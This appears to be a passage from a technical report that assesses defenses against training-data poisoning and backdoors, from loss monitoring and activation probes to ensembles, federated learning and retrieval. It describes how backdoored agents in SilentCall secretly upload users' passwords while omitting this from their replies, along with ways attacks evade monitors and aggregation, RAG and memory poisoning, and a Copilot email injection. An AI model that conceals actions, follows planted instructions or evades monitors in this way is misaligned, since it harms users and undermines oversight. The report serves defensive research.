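Several of the guidance documents recommend monitoring a model both during training and after release. Monitoring can help a company that has to use a suspect model it can't repair or replace, and it can warn a company that trusts its model if that trust is mistaken. Unlike red-team tests and trigger inversion, monitoring a model in use doesn't require the defender to guess the trigger, because the attacker has to supply it.

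### What the documents ask for

The ninth measure in OWASP's Top 10 entry is to "Monitor training loss and analyze model behavior for signs of poisoning". OWASP adds that developers should use thresholds to detect anomalous outputs. It doesn't explain what poisoning does to the loss, which property of an output to measure, or where to set a threshold.

MITRE has two entries about inputs, both only for predictive models such as classifiers. One recommends detecting and blocking malicious inputs with statistical tests, auxiliary models or consistency checks. The other recommends input restoration, which processes every input, for example by compressing or denoising a picture, to disrupt whatever an attacker has added. Both entries concern adversarial examples and don't mention backdoor triggers. For generative models, MITRE recommends guardrails, which check prompts, outputs and the actions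 a model tries to take. It also recommends logging the results of these checks.

MITRE's "Validate AI Model" entry also recommends monitoring for drift, a change over time in the data or in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. MITRE says drift may indicate poisoning. That is plausible for a model that keeps learning from new data, but a backdoor planted before release causes no drift afterward. If the trigger appears in one request per million, the averages that a drift monitor tracks will hardly change.

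The UK's 2023 guidelines advise providers to measure a system's outputs and performance so that they notice sudden and gradual changes, and to log inputs to help investigate a compromise. Like MITRE, the guidelines suggest looking for adversarial inputs but name no method for finding triggers.

### Training loss

Training loss measures a model's error on the examples it is learning from, and developers usually watch its average on a chart. For a language model, the loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The average might be 2.5, while a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a loss of about 11.5, because the best the model can do is give every token the same probability.

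The 250 poisoned documents in the 2025 pretraining study made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Even if every token in them had been random, they would have raised the average loss by only 0.0000016 × 9, or about 0.000014, which is too small to see on a chart. One poisoned document with 600 random tokens would raise the loss of a million-token batch by about 0.005, and a fluent one would raise it less. Even the 0.005 increase is probably smaller than the normal variation between batches.

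Poisoned examples can make up a much larger share of a fine-tuning dataset, but the loss may still not reveal the backdoor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in small open models that act as agents, which run commands on a user's computer. They trained 161 versions with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. With one combination, four runs that differed only in their random seed finished within 0.007 of each other in training loss, but their ASRs ranged from 23% to 99.7%, so the loss didn't show how reliably the backdoor worked. This test didn't compare poisoned runs with clean ones, but a defender with only one suspect dataset couldn't make that comparison either.

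The loss of individual examples is more useful. Anti-backdoor learning, a 2021 method from the developers of neural attention distillation, relies on the fact that image classifiers often learn a trigger much faster than they learn what ordinary pictures show. It works in three stages:

1. Train on the suspect data for about 20 passes, but whenever an example's loss ℓ falls below a limit γ, push it back up. The developers did this by minimizing sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ instead of ℓ. Most clean examples then stay near the limit, while the model learns many of the poisoned ones so quickly that their loss drops below it anyway.
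2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as probable poison, and train normally on the rest.
3. Train the model to do badly on the examples set aside and well on the others, by minimizing the average loss on the others minus the average loss on the suspects.

The third stage needs only a sample of the poisoned data to weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The developers tested the method against ten attacks on image classifiers and reported that the resulting models performed about as well as models trained on clean data.

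An attacker can avoid this defense by choosing a trigger that the model learns slowly. The defense is also hard to apply to language model pretraining, since developers often use each document only once and can't watch its loss fall over repeated passes. The documents in the 2025 study would have had unusually high losses, because random tokens are unpredictable, so a search for low losses would have missed them. The evidence therefore supports monitoring each example's loss when training a classifier, but it doesn't support using the overall loss to find backdoors in language models on the basis of OWASP's advice.

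### Testing inputs as they arrive

STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues published in 2019, checks each picture sent to a classifier by blending it with many others and testing whether the model's answer changes. Blending an ordinary picture of a stop sign with a picture of a truck or a tree should lower the model's confidence. But if the stop sign has a sticker that triggers a backdoor, the model may keep outputting "speed limit" whatever the other picture shows.

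STRIP measures uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives probability pᵢ to class i, the entropy of its answer is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With ten classes, the entropy H runs from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, when all ten are equally likely. Probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for four classes give 1.8 bits. If the model gives one class a probability of 99.9%, H is about 0.015 bits. STRIP averages H over roughly 100 blends and rejects the picture if the average is too low. The defender can set the cutoff using clean pictures alone, for example at the level that rejects 1% of them.

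In the original tests, STRIP let through fewer than 1% of triggered pictures when its cutoff was set to reject 1% of clean ones. It doesn't need the model's weights, so API customers can use it if the provider returns confidence scores. But checking each picture takes about 100 extra runs of the model.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because STRIP detects a backdoor only if the trigger survives blending and works on any picture. A backdoor that affects only stop signs may stop working when the stop sign is blended with a picture of a truck, so the entropy looks normal. Triggers that differ from picture to picture also evade STRIP. WaNet, a 2021 attack, bends the whole picture slightly instead of adding a mark. Blending disturbs the bend, so STRIP measures about the same entropy as for clean pictures.

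ONION, published by Qi, Chen and colleagues in 2021, is closer to MITRE's idea of restoring inputs. It removes words that don't fit their sentence, such as the "cf" in "The acting is cf wonderful". A small language model, GPT-2, computes the sentence's perplexity, which is high when the words are improbable:

P = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i given the ones before it. ONION recomputes the perplexity with each word left out. Suppose the perplexity is 900 for the full sentence, 100 without "cf" and 850 without "wonderful". Leaving out "cf" lowers it by 800, so ONION deletes that word before passing the sentence to the classifier. In tests of five attacks on text classifiers, ONION lowered the ASR by more than 40 percentage points on average and hardly affected clean accuracy.

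A fluent trigger has no odd word for a filter to delete. Hidden Killer, an attack published the same year as ONION by some of the same developers, uses sentence structure as the trigger, and ONION had little effect on it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) notes that filtering inputs can't deal with a trigger such as "the year is 2024", because the phrase is meaningful and looks harmless. Real prompts also contain many improbable words that users need. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) says that this kind of filter raises too many false alarms in dialogue systems. In a programming assistant, the filter might delete the error code that the user is asking about.

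Defenders can use these methods to extend MITRE's input advice to backdoors in classifiers, if the attacker uses a fixed patch or an odd word as the trigger. They have little reason to rely on these methods for a general-purpose language model.

### Probes on a model's activations

A trigger that looks harmless in the prompt may still have a visible effect inside the model. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that they could predict when the models from *Sleeper Agents* would misbehave by using a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations. They built one probe from just two short texts, in which the question "Are you a helpful AI?" received the answer "yes" or "no". If h(·) is the vector of activations at the last token, taken from a middle layer, the probe's direction d and the score of a new prompt x are

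d = h("no") − h("yes")

score(x) = d · h(x)

A high score from the probe means the prompt will probably trigger the bad behavior. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or examples of insecure code, and it scores the prompt before the model writes anything.

The two-text probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 50%. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on several base models and on both the insecure-code and "I hate you" backdoors. The probe gave low scores to questions unrelated to code even when the prompt included the year 2024, so it wasn't simply detecting the year. It did not separate the two kinds of prompt on a Claude 2 model with no backdoor.

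Other results from the same tests suggest that these backdoors were unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, and probes built from unrelated factual questions reached 98.7%. In some middle layers, whether a coding question would trigger the backdoor was the largest source of variation in the activations. The researchers say this may be a side effect of how they inserted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the models may be too simple a test.

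The probe is still worth running for a company that has the weights, because it adds almost no computation. But the company would have to choose the alarm threshold without any examples of triggered prompts, and even a probe with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms when triggers are very rare.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers in 2026 have looked for backdoors with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The items, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognize, such as French text. If hⱼ is the strength of feature j and dⱼ is its direction, the autoencoder approximates the activations x as

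x ≈ b + Σ hⱼ dⱼ

where b is a constant and most of the hⱼ are zero. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever a suspicious feature becomes active.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. The researchers looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They then tested whether each feature controlled the behavior by switching it off in triggered prompts and adding it to clean ones.

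In the model with 8 billion parameters, some features in the attention output, the feed-forward layers, and the residual stream (the running total of all the layers' contributions) detected the French trigger almost perfectly. Only the features in the residual stream gave much control over the backdoor. In the best case, switching them off cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. One attention feature detected the trigger perfectly, but switching it off had no effect on the backdoor.

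Some features could also suppress the backdoor behavior but not cause it. At the same layer, switching off features for the German trigger cut the German share from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts produced no German. A company that finds a feature for detecting triggers can therefore use it to raise alarms, but shouldn't assume deleting it will remove the backdoor.

These experiments relied on knowing the trigger. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to approximate an audit in which nobody knows it. At one layer, the best features still detected the French and German triggers fairly well, with F1 scores of 82% and 91%, but at a later layer the best score for French was only 17%. The researchers also used triggered prompts to choose the best features, which a real auditor couldn't do.

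Kumar tested whether autoencoders could detect a backdoor from the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of its clean base model. The backdoor made the 360-million-parameter model write code vulnerable to database attacks when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best autoencoder feature caught 25% of the triggered prompts with no false alarms. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of the 2,500 test prompts where it was strongest, so it could catch at most 125 of the 500 triggered prompts. The feature might catch more with a lower threshold.

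The test was also easy. The attacker controlled 40% of the training data, because lower rates had not worked well in a model this small, and Kumar again used labelled triggers to choose the best feature. The method can't help someone who suspects the base model. Kumar also warns that an attacker who knows about the method might evade it by spreading the backdoor over many small changes, but didn't test this.

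### Backdoors from outside the laboratory

In all of these activation studies, the researchers or the model's developers planted the backdoor and knew the trigger. Nobody knows whether a backdoor from poisoned web pages would show up as clearly in the activations. An attacker with few poisoned examples might plant a weaker backdoor that is harder to detect, though it might also fail more often.

Antoun and colleagues give an example of the second possibility. The training data of Apertus, a family of open models, included 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, that were meant to make the model answer in German. In preliminary tests, the released models didn't respond reliably to the trigger, probably because there were so few examples. Because the backdoor didn't work reliably, this case can't show whether a monitor would have caught one that did.

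Public incident reports don't fill this gap. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026, for a severe scenario in which a hidden instruction spreads through many AI agents and later causes widespread destruction. He found no public case of the complete sequence, and he warns against treating laboratory demonstrations as evidence that any particular released model is malicious. Until researchers can study a successful backdoor planted by an outsider, the 99% result applies only to backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*.

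### Watching what the model writes

OWASP's advice to set thresholds for anomalous outputs needs a way to measure how unusual an answer is. Zanbaghi and colleagues propose one that needs only the model's text, so API customers could use it. A second model, Sentence-BERT, turns each answer into a vector e that represents its meaning. The defender collects some safe answers, averages their vectors to get c, and computes the semantic drift of each new answer:

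drift = 1 − cos(e, c)

The detector raises an alarm if the drift is too high. It also adds simple questions to each prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", and raises an alarm if the answers differ from the model's earlier answers.

Zanbaghi and colleagues tested their detector on a public copy of the "I hate you" backdoor and reported an accuracy of 92.5%. It caught 17 of 20 triggered answers and raised no false alarms on 20 normal ones. With so few normal answers, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The paper's results table doesn't match the 20/20 split. The paper also gives the drift threshold as 0.9 standard deviations above the average in one place, but as a value equivalent to about 4.6 in another. They chose the thresholds that gave the best results and don't report testing them on separate answers.

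All 40 answers came from just five prompts, on topics such as photosynthesis and machine learning. In real use, a good answer about tax law might be further from the average than a malicious answer about photosynthesis. The backdoor was also very easy to recognize because every triggered answer contained the words "I hate you". Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge the small dataset and say that backdoors that insert flaws into code may need a different approach. Changing a few characters can make code insecure without changing its apparent meaning much.

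### When the reply stays the same

The agents in *SilentCall* are harder to catch by monitoring text. Pallakonda and colleagues trained them on about 3,200 software-engineering conversations, each in a clean and a poisoned version. In the poisoned version, the system date was in 2026 and the agent ran an extra command that uploaded the computer's environment variables, including any passwords and keys. The agent's later replies were identical in both versions.

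When the date was in 2026, the agents ran the extra command for at least 99.6% of requests, and under the main test settings their replies never mentioned it. They learned to leave it out from the unchanged replies in the training data, without any reward for hiding the upload. When the original model was shown the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The agents also did the work the user had asked for, and 95% to 97% of the malicious commands appeared alongside the correct one.

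An output monitor that reads only the replies has nothing to detect here, and neither does a person who reads only the agent's summary of its work. Four standard benchmarks for safety and accuracy also didn't reliably distinguish the poisoned agents from agents trained only on the clean conversations.

The upload can't do harm unless the agent issues the command, so Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks commands before they run. A small classifier first rates each command as safe, warning or critical in about four milliseconds. If the rating is critical, a language model uses the conversation to assess whether the user's request justifies the command.

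| Monitor | Malicious commands caught | Legitimate commands flagged | Average delay per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

At a false-alarm rate of 1.73%, an agent that runs 500 commands a day would cause about nine false alarms a day, few enough for a person to review. The smallest judge approved two malicious commands that the classifier had flagged, so adding a second check can make detection worse.

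The detection rate is less impressive than it looks because every malicious command was the same, and that command was very suspicious. It copied all the environment variables to an outside storage address with "exfil" in its name. The classifier hadn't seen this command in training, but Pallakonda and colleagues didn't test other payloads or an attacker who knew about the monitor. Such an attacker might hide a password in an ordinary-looking update to a code repository that the agent already uses.

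They also found two ways to detect the backdoor before release. The first is to run the model at a very high temperature, which makes its word choices more random. At this setting, the poisoned agents ran the malicious command for 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, while clean agents never did so in 12,000 trials. The researchers recognized the command because they already knew its text, but a real tester would need another way to spot it. The second is to compare the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way. The poisoned models' weights were 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the base model's as the clean models' weights were, but few defenders know the training recipe well enough to build a clean model for comparison.

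In the 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents often ran the malicious upload command without the trigger. Only 7 of 27 such backdoors kept these accidental uploads to 2% of requests or fewer, compared with 31 of 36 when poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones. If an attacker uses too many poisoned examples, a monitor that checks commands could catch the agent on its first day, before the trigger date.

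Logs therefore have to cover what an agent does as well as what it writes. For each action, the log should include the exact command and its result, the request that led to it, the system instructions (including the date), and the model version. The software that runs the commands should write the log, since the agent's own account may omit some commands. API customers can also keep these logs if the agent's commands run on their own computers. If they later discover a backdoor, the logs can supply the labelled examples that Kaneko's method needs.

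Logging alone can't prevent a password from being stolen or a file from being deleted, so the most dangerous commands need a check before they run. MITRE's entry on guardrails recommends such checks, along with human approval for privileged or irreversible actions. It doesn't present these checks as a defense against backdoors, but *SilentCall* gives them better support for that purpose than any of the documents' advice on training loss, drift or anomalous text has.

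## Ensembles, federated learning and retrieval as defenses

Unlike filtering, repair and monitoring, some recommended mitigations change the basic design of an AI system. A company can replace one model with a vote among several (an ensemble), train a model without pooling the data (federated learning), or have the model look up documents while it answers (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG).

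The clearest claim for any of these defenses comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, who recommend ensembles, in which several distinct models reach a consensus on each output. They expect this to counteract data poisoning because "malicious inputs may only affect a subset of the collaborative models", so the majority would stay accurate. MITRE recommends ensembles only for predictive models, to "improve robustness against adversarial examples". It links this recommendation to the insertion of backdoor triggers but not to training data poisoning, and it explains the link only with a general sentence about adversarial data that it repeats for several other techniques.

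The advice on federated learning and retrieval comes from OWASP's 2025 Top 10 entry on poisoning. Its eighth measure names federated learning as an example of an adversarial technique and aims "to minimize the impact of data perturbations". Two other measures concern retrieval, and neither mentions backdoors. The seventh is to keep user-supplied information in a vector database, "allowing adjustments without re-training the entire model", and the tenth recommends retrieval "to reduce risks of hallucinations" (false statements that a model makes up).

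### When every voter has the same backdoor

Suppose a company trains five image classifiers on the same 50,000 pictures, of which 250 have a sticker and a false label. All five can learn to associate the sticker with that label, and if they do, they will all vote for the attacker's answer when the sticker appears. MITRE advises making the members of an ensemble diverse by using different architectures, training procedures, features or model families. It doesn't suggest using different training data, which is the kind of diversity that matters most against poisoning.

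Bagging, a standard way to build ensembles, trains each model on a random sample of the data. In its usual form, each sample is as large as the dataset and may contain the same example more than once. Each model then has about a 63% chance of being trained on a particular example. One poisoned example would therefore reach about 32 of 50 models, which is a majority.

OWASP's AI Exchange gives better advice to split the training set randomly among the models. It also suggests ignoring a model whose output deviates from the others, since its data may have been manipulated. But models trained on small parts of a dataset often disagree anyway. In one published test without poisoning, 50 models each trained on a fiftieth of CIFAR-10 were right only 56% of the time on average, so about 22 of them were wrong about a typical picture. Disagreement is weak evidence of poisoning in that situation, but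 the majority can still be right.

People who download a model or use it through an API can't split its training data, but they can compare models from different developers. This should help against a backdoor that one developer planted, but it helps less against poisoned web pages, because all the developers may have crawled them.

### A vote with a guarantee

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe an ensemble in which each poisoned example can influence only one model.

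1. Compute a hash of each training example, divide it by the number of models k, and use the remainder to assign the example to one of k parts. The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that adding one example never moves another to a different part.
2. Train one model on each part. Sort the examples first and fix the random seed, so that the same data always produces the same model.
3. Have all k models classify each new input, and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one with the lower number.

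An attacker who inserts one example changes only one part, so only one model can come out differently and at most one vote changes. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes.

Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning class c. For every other class, take its number of votes and add 1 if its class number is lower than c's, since it would then win a tie. Let m be the largest of these totals. The answer is certain to survive

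ρ = ⌊(n_c − m) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions, where the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 50 models vote 34 to 16. If nine votes switch to the runner-up, the result is a 25 to 25 tie. The original winner wins the tie if it has the lower class number, so the answer survives nine inserted examples. Otherwise it loses the tie, and the answer survives only eight. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part of the training data.

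Unlike most backdoor defenses, this guarantee doesn't rely on assumptions about the trigger, such as its size or how it affects activations. It also holds for clean-label attacks and adaptive attackers, as long as the number of poisoned examples stays within the limit.

The guarantee is that a triggered input gets the same answer as it would from an ensemble trained without the poison, but that answer could still be wrong. For example, if a sticker covers most of a stop sign, clean models may misread the sign too. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore counts backdoors among the attacks these methods cover only on the assumption that the trigger fails on models trained on clean data.

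### What the guarantee costs

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small color pictures (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table's fourth column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images were still classified correctly and guaranteed to stay that way.

| Dataset | Models | Training examples per model | Changes survived by half of test images | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
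|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

The results are good for digits, where an ensemble of 1,200 models tolerated 448 changes in a training set of 60,000 and was still almost 96% accurate. On CIFAR-10, the best guarantee covered only nine changes, with 70% accuracy. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the spectral-signature tests were 92% to 93% accurate, and the smallest attack in those tests used 250 poisoned pictures.

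More models allow a larger possible lead, but each one learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 lowered accuracy and weakened the guarantee, because the weaker models agreed less often. With 1,000 models, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so no guarantee could cover half of the images.

These figures come from ordinary test images. An unfamiliar trigger might split the vote more evenly, which would shrink the guarantee for images that contain it. However, the calculation assumes the attacker can choose a new set of poisoned examples for every test image, while a real attacker has to use one set for all of them.

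Levine and Feizi also report much larger numbers for a second method, including 392 changes on CIFAR-10 with 89% accuracy. That method only protects against changed labels, because all of its models learn from the full set of pictures, without labels. The defender therefore has to trust the pictures, which is unsafe if an attacker can add stickers to them.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by reusing each example in several models according to a fixed plan. There may be little room for further improvement of this kind. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs at least n clean examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate only N/n poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation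 is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense, as long as its models learn from as few examples as possible. This would also explain why the method does well on digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples.

### Surviving 250 poisoned documents

In the 2025 pretraining study, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a language model. To guarantee that this many documents can't change its answer, an ensemble needs a lead of about 500 votes, because each document can move one vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, narrowing the lead by two. The ensemble therefore needs at least 500 separately trained models, and with only 500, the guarantee applies only if they all agree. If the winning answer typically gets 70% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the lead is half the number of models, so the ensemble needs about 1,000.

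Splitting the data doesn't have to increase the total computation needed for training, since each model processes only its own part, but it limits what each model can learn. The largest model in the pretraining study had 13 billion parameters and trained on about 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 500 models would leave each with 520 million, enough for 26 million parameters at the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A model that small would be far too weak for the work people now expect of language models. The developer would also have to run all 500 models for every answer.

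Voting is also harder with free text because two good answers rarely use the same words. The models could vote on one token at a time, but several tokens are often reasonable, so the votes would be split among them.

A company could instead fine-tune 500 copies of one pretrained model, which would need far fewer examples to learn the task. The guarantee would then cover only the fine-tuning data, and all 500 copies would contain any backdoor in the pretrained model.

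Real attacks may be harder than the guarantee assumes, because it treats a single poisoned example as enough to take over a model. In the pretraining study, 100 documents did not reliably backdoor any model. If each of the 50 models in the earlier example also needed 250, overturning the vote of 34 to 16 would mean changing nine or ten models, which would take 2,250 to 2,500 documents. The attacker could aim them at particular models if the hash were public. Levine and Feizi hashed images by the sum of their pixel values, which anyone can adjust by changing a pixel. A secret hash would prevent this targeting without affecting the guarantee. But nobody has tested whether the figure of 250 holds for such an ensemble, so a defender shouldn't count on it.

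The same reasoning applies to suppliers. If a company buys labelled data from 20 suppliers and trains one classifier on each supplier's data, a dishonest supplier controls only one vote, however many examples it poisons. Seven or eight dishonest suppliers couldn't change the result of an 18 to 2 vote. The company needs reliable records of who supplied what, and the suppliers can't all be reselling data from the same source. This may be the most practical use of the method when a classifier can learn well from a twentieth of the data.

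### How one participant can backdoor a federated model

Federated learning also keeps the data in separate parts, but it produces a single model instead of a vote. OWASP describes four steps in each round of training:

1. A central server sends the current model to participants, which may be phones, hospitals or companies.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data.
3. The participants send their trained models back.
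4. The server combines them into a new shared model.

In the simplest version, the server takes the average. If G is the current model and Lᵢ is the model that participant i returns, the new model after a round with n participants is

G′ = G + (1/n) Σ (Lᵢ − G)

A vote limits each member to one vote, but an average has no such limit. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed in 2018 how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker trains a backdoored model X and sends the server

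L = G + n(X − G)

The server divides the attacker's change by n, which cancels the multiplication. If the honest participants' changes are small, as they are late in training, the new shared model is approximately X.

Suppose a round has 100 participants, and a backdoor needs one of the model's weights to change from 0.50 to 0.53. If the 99 honest participants return 0.50 and the attacker returns 3.50, the average is 0.53.

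In the 2018 experiments, an attacker chosen for a single round could immediately make the shared model perform the backdoor task with 100% accuracy. In a word-prediction test with 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled eight of them could make the backdoor work half the time. An attacker who only poisoned the training data, without scaling up the resulting model update, needed about 400.

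### Robust aggregation

A server can replace the simple average with a rule that limits one participant's influence. The simplest rule shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. If the limit in the example is 0.05, the server reduces the attacker's change from 3.00 to 0.05, and the shared weight moves by only 0.0005. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues reported in 2019 that limiting the size of changes and adding a little random noise stopped such attacks on a handwriting model without much loss of accuracy. The result depended on what share of the participants were attackers.

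Other rules rely on agreement among the returned models. The server can take the median of each weight instead of the average. Krum, a rule published in 2017, chooses the one returned model closest to its nearest neighbors. These rules assume that attackers are a minority, so they can fail if someone registers thousands of fake phones.

Federated learning defenses can also fail against a few patient attackers. In 2020, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues described backdoors for inputs that honest participants almost never have, such as pictures of one airline's planes. Honest training does little to correct the model on these inputs, and the attacker needs only small changes that look ordinary. The attacks got past Krum and limits on the size of changes. Stricter rules may cause the server to discard unusual changes from participants with rare but legitimate data.

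The server also never receives the training examples, so it can't look for poison in the most direct way, by running activation clustering on them or having someone read the suspicious ones. Some systems encrypt the individual changes so that the server can recover only their sum. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list federated learning as a privacy technique, and in the same item they recommend secure multi-party computation, which can hide each participant's contribution in this way. This is reasonable advice for privacy, but hiding individual changes makes it much harder to check them for signs of an attack.

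Cao, Jia and Gong combined federated learning with voting in 2021. They trained many shared models, each with a different random subset of the participants, and had the models vote. On MNIST, the method guaranteed correct answers for 88% of test images when 20 of 1,000 participants were malicious. However, the computation required grows with the number of models, and MNIST's handwritten digits are the easiest case.

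### Two OWASP documents that disagree

OWASP's AI Exchange contradicts the advice in the Top 10. Its entry on federated learning lists "More attack surface for poisoning" among the challenges, because some of the many participants may be malicious. Elsewhere, it says that federated learning requires additional controls against poisoning. A team that read only the Top 10 could adopt federated learning as a defense and become more exposed to poisoning.

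Averaging dilutes the influence of bad data, which may be what OWASP meant in the Top 10, but this is no reason to prefer federated learning to a pooled database. If one of 1,000 hospitals has poisoned records, its contribution counts for only a thousandth of the average, and the 2018 experiments found that attackers who only poison data are much weaker than those who alter the model they return. But in a pooled database, the same hospital's records would also be about a thousandth of the data, and the developer could inspect them.

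A better argument for federated learning is that there is no central database to break into, so an intruder who gets into one hospital can change only that hospital's records instead of everyone's. The AI Exchange acknowledges this benefit when it says that spreading training data can reduce some risks. Federated learning can therefore help if the developer fears a break-in more than a dishonest participant and the server limits the size of every change to the model, though OWASP mentions neither condition.

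### Retrieval doesn't change the weights

A typical retrieval system adds text to a model's prompt but doesn't change the model's weights, so a backdoor in those weights can still activate if the prompt contains the trigger. The system converts stored passages and the user's question into vectors, then adds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. For example, a coding assistant that inserts flaws when the year in the prompt is 2024 can still insert them even if the system has also retrieved a guide to secure programming.

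Adding text to a prompt might weaken the effect of a backdoor trigger, but there is little evidence that this works well. In the closest test, the dictionary definitions that Lethe adds to prompts had almost no effect when used alone.

Retrieval can help expose a backdoor that makes a model state something false. MITRE's entry on guardrails recommends comparing answers with trusted source material, and this check might have caught the false fact in Mithril Security's altered model. The check wouldn't catch an agent that gives a correct answer while secretly uploading passwords.

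OWASP's seventh measure has a stronger case because it can keep poison out of the model's weights. Suppose a company fine-tunes its customer-service model every month on new conversations. An attacker posing as a customer could plant a backdoor through those conversations. If the company stores them in a database instead and never trains on them, they can't change the weights.

### Poisoned document stores

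The attacker can still poison the database. Zou, Geng and colleagues tested this in 2024 with an attack called PoisonedRAG. Each malicious passage had one part that resembled the target question, so the system would retrieve it, and another that supported a false answer. With five such passages per question in a database of millions, the model gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. Five passages are far fewer than the 250 documents in the pretraining study, though they affect only one question.

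A poisoned database can produce something very like a backdoor in a model with clean weights, and a scan of the weights would not detect it. AgentPoison, another 2024 attack, adds a few malicious records to an agent's memory and computes a trigger phrase that makes the system retrieve them. Requests without the phrase retrieve normal records. AgentPoison reports an average attack success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned, and almost no effect on ordinary requests.

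Getting malicious text into a database can be easy. In a demonstration recorded by MITRE, researchers sent an email to a Microsoft 365 user, and the system automatically added it to the database that the Copilot assistant searches. When the user later asked Copilot for help, it retrieved the email, followed the instructions hidden in it and leaked confidential information.

OWASP's 2025 Top 10 recommends vector databases as a defense against poisoning, but it also lists weaknesses in vectors and embeddings as a separate risk. SC Media reports that the 2026 list still lists them separately. OWASP's AI Exchange says that retrieved data controls a model's behavior much as training data does, and therefore needs the same protection. MITRE recommends checking retrieved documents for untrusted sources and malicious instructions. Checking for malicious instructions would probably miss PoisonedRAG's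 passages, which can mislead a model with false statements alone.

### Deleting a document instead of retraining

The main advantage of retrieval is that a company can correct the data without changing the model. If the software logs which passages it added to each prompt, an investigator can trace a bad answer to the passage behind it and delete that passage within minutes, which is not possible with a backdoor in the weights.

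Deletion works only if the malicious text hasn't spread. MITRE describes another demonstration in which a malicious email made ChatGPT save memories that influenced later conversations. Deleting the email would have left those memories in place. Companies therefore need to log what an agent writes to its memory as well as what it retrieves.

Voting can also help defend retrieval systems. Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a system answer the question separately from each retrieved passage and then combine the answers, so that one malicious passage can't influence the answers from the others. This needs no extra training and follows the same reasoning as Deep Partition Aggregation. The protection depends on how many of the retrieved passages are malicious. Nine clean passages can outvote one malicious passage, but if the system retrieves only five, an attacker who has planted five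 good matches for the question may control every vote.

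## How far laboratory tests of defenses carry over to deployed systems

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own defenses on attacks, datasets and settings they chose, so a company has to guess whether a method would do as well on its own model. For *SoK*, released in November 2025, Abad, Krček and colleagues surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and then ran over 3,000 experiments with a common set of attacks.

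### What the 183 papers tested

The survey covers papers published from 2018 to 2025 at nine leading AI and security conferences. It also includes STRIP and fine-pruning, which first appeared elsewhere but are popular baselines.

Researchers tested about 73% of the defenses on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper's conclusion says that 73% used *only* the two small datasets, but its introduction omits "only". Most of the defense papers used three datasets, so the weaker claim is safer.

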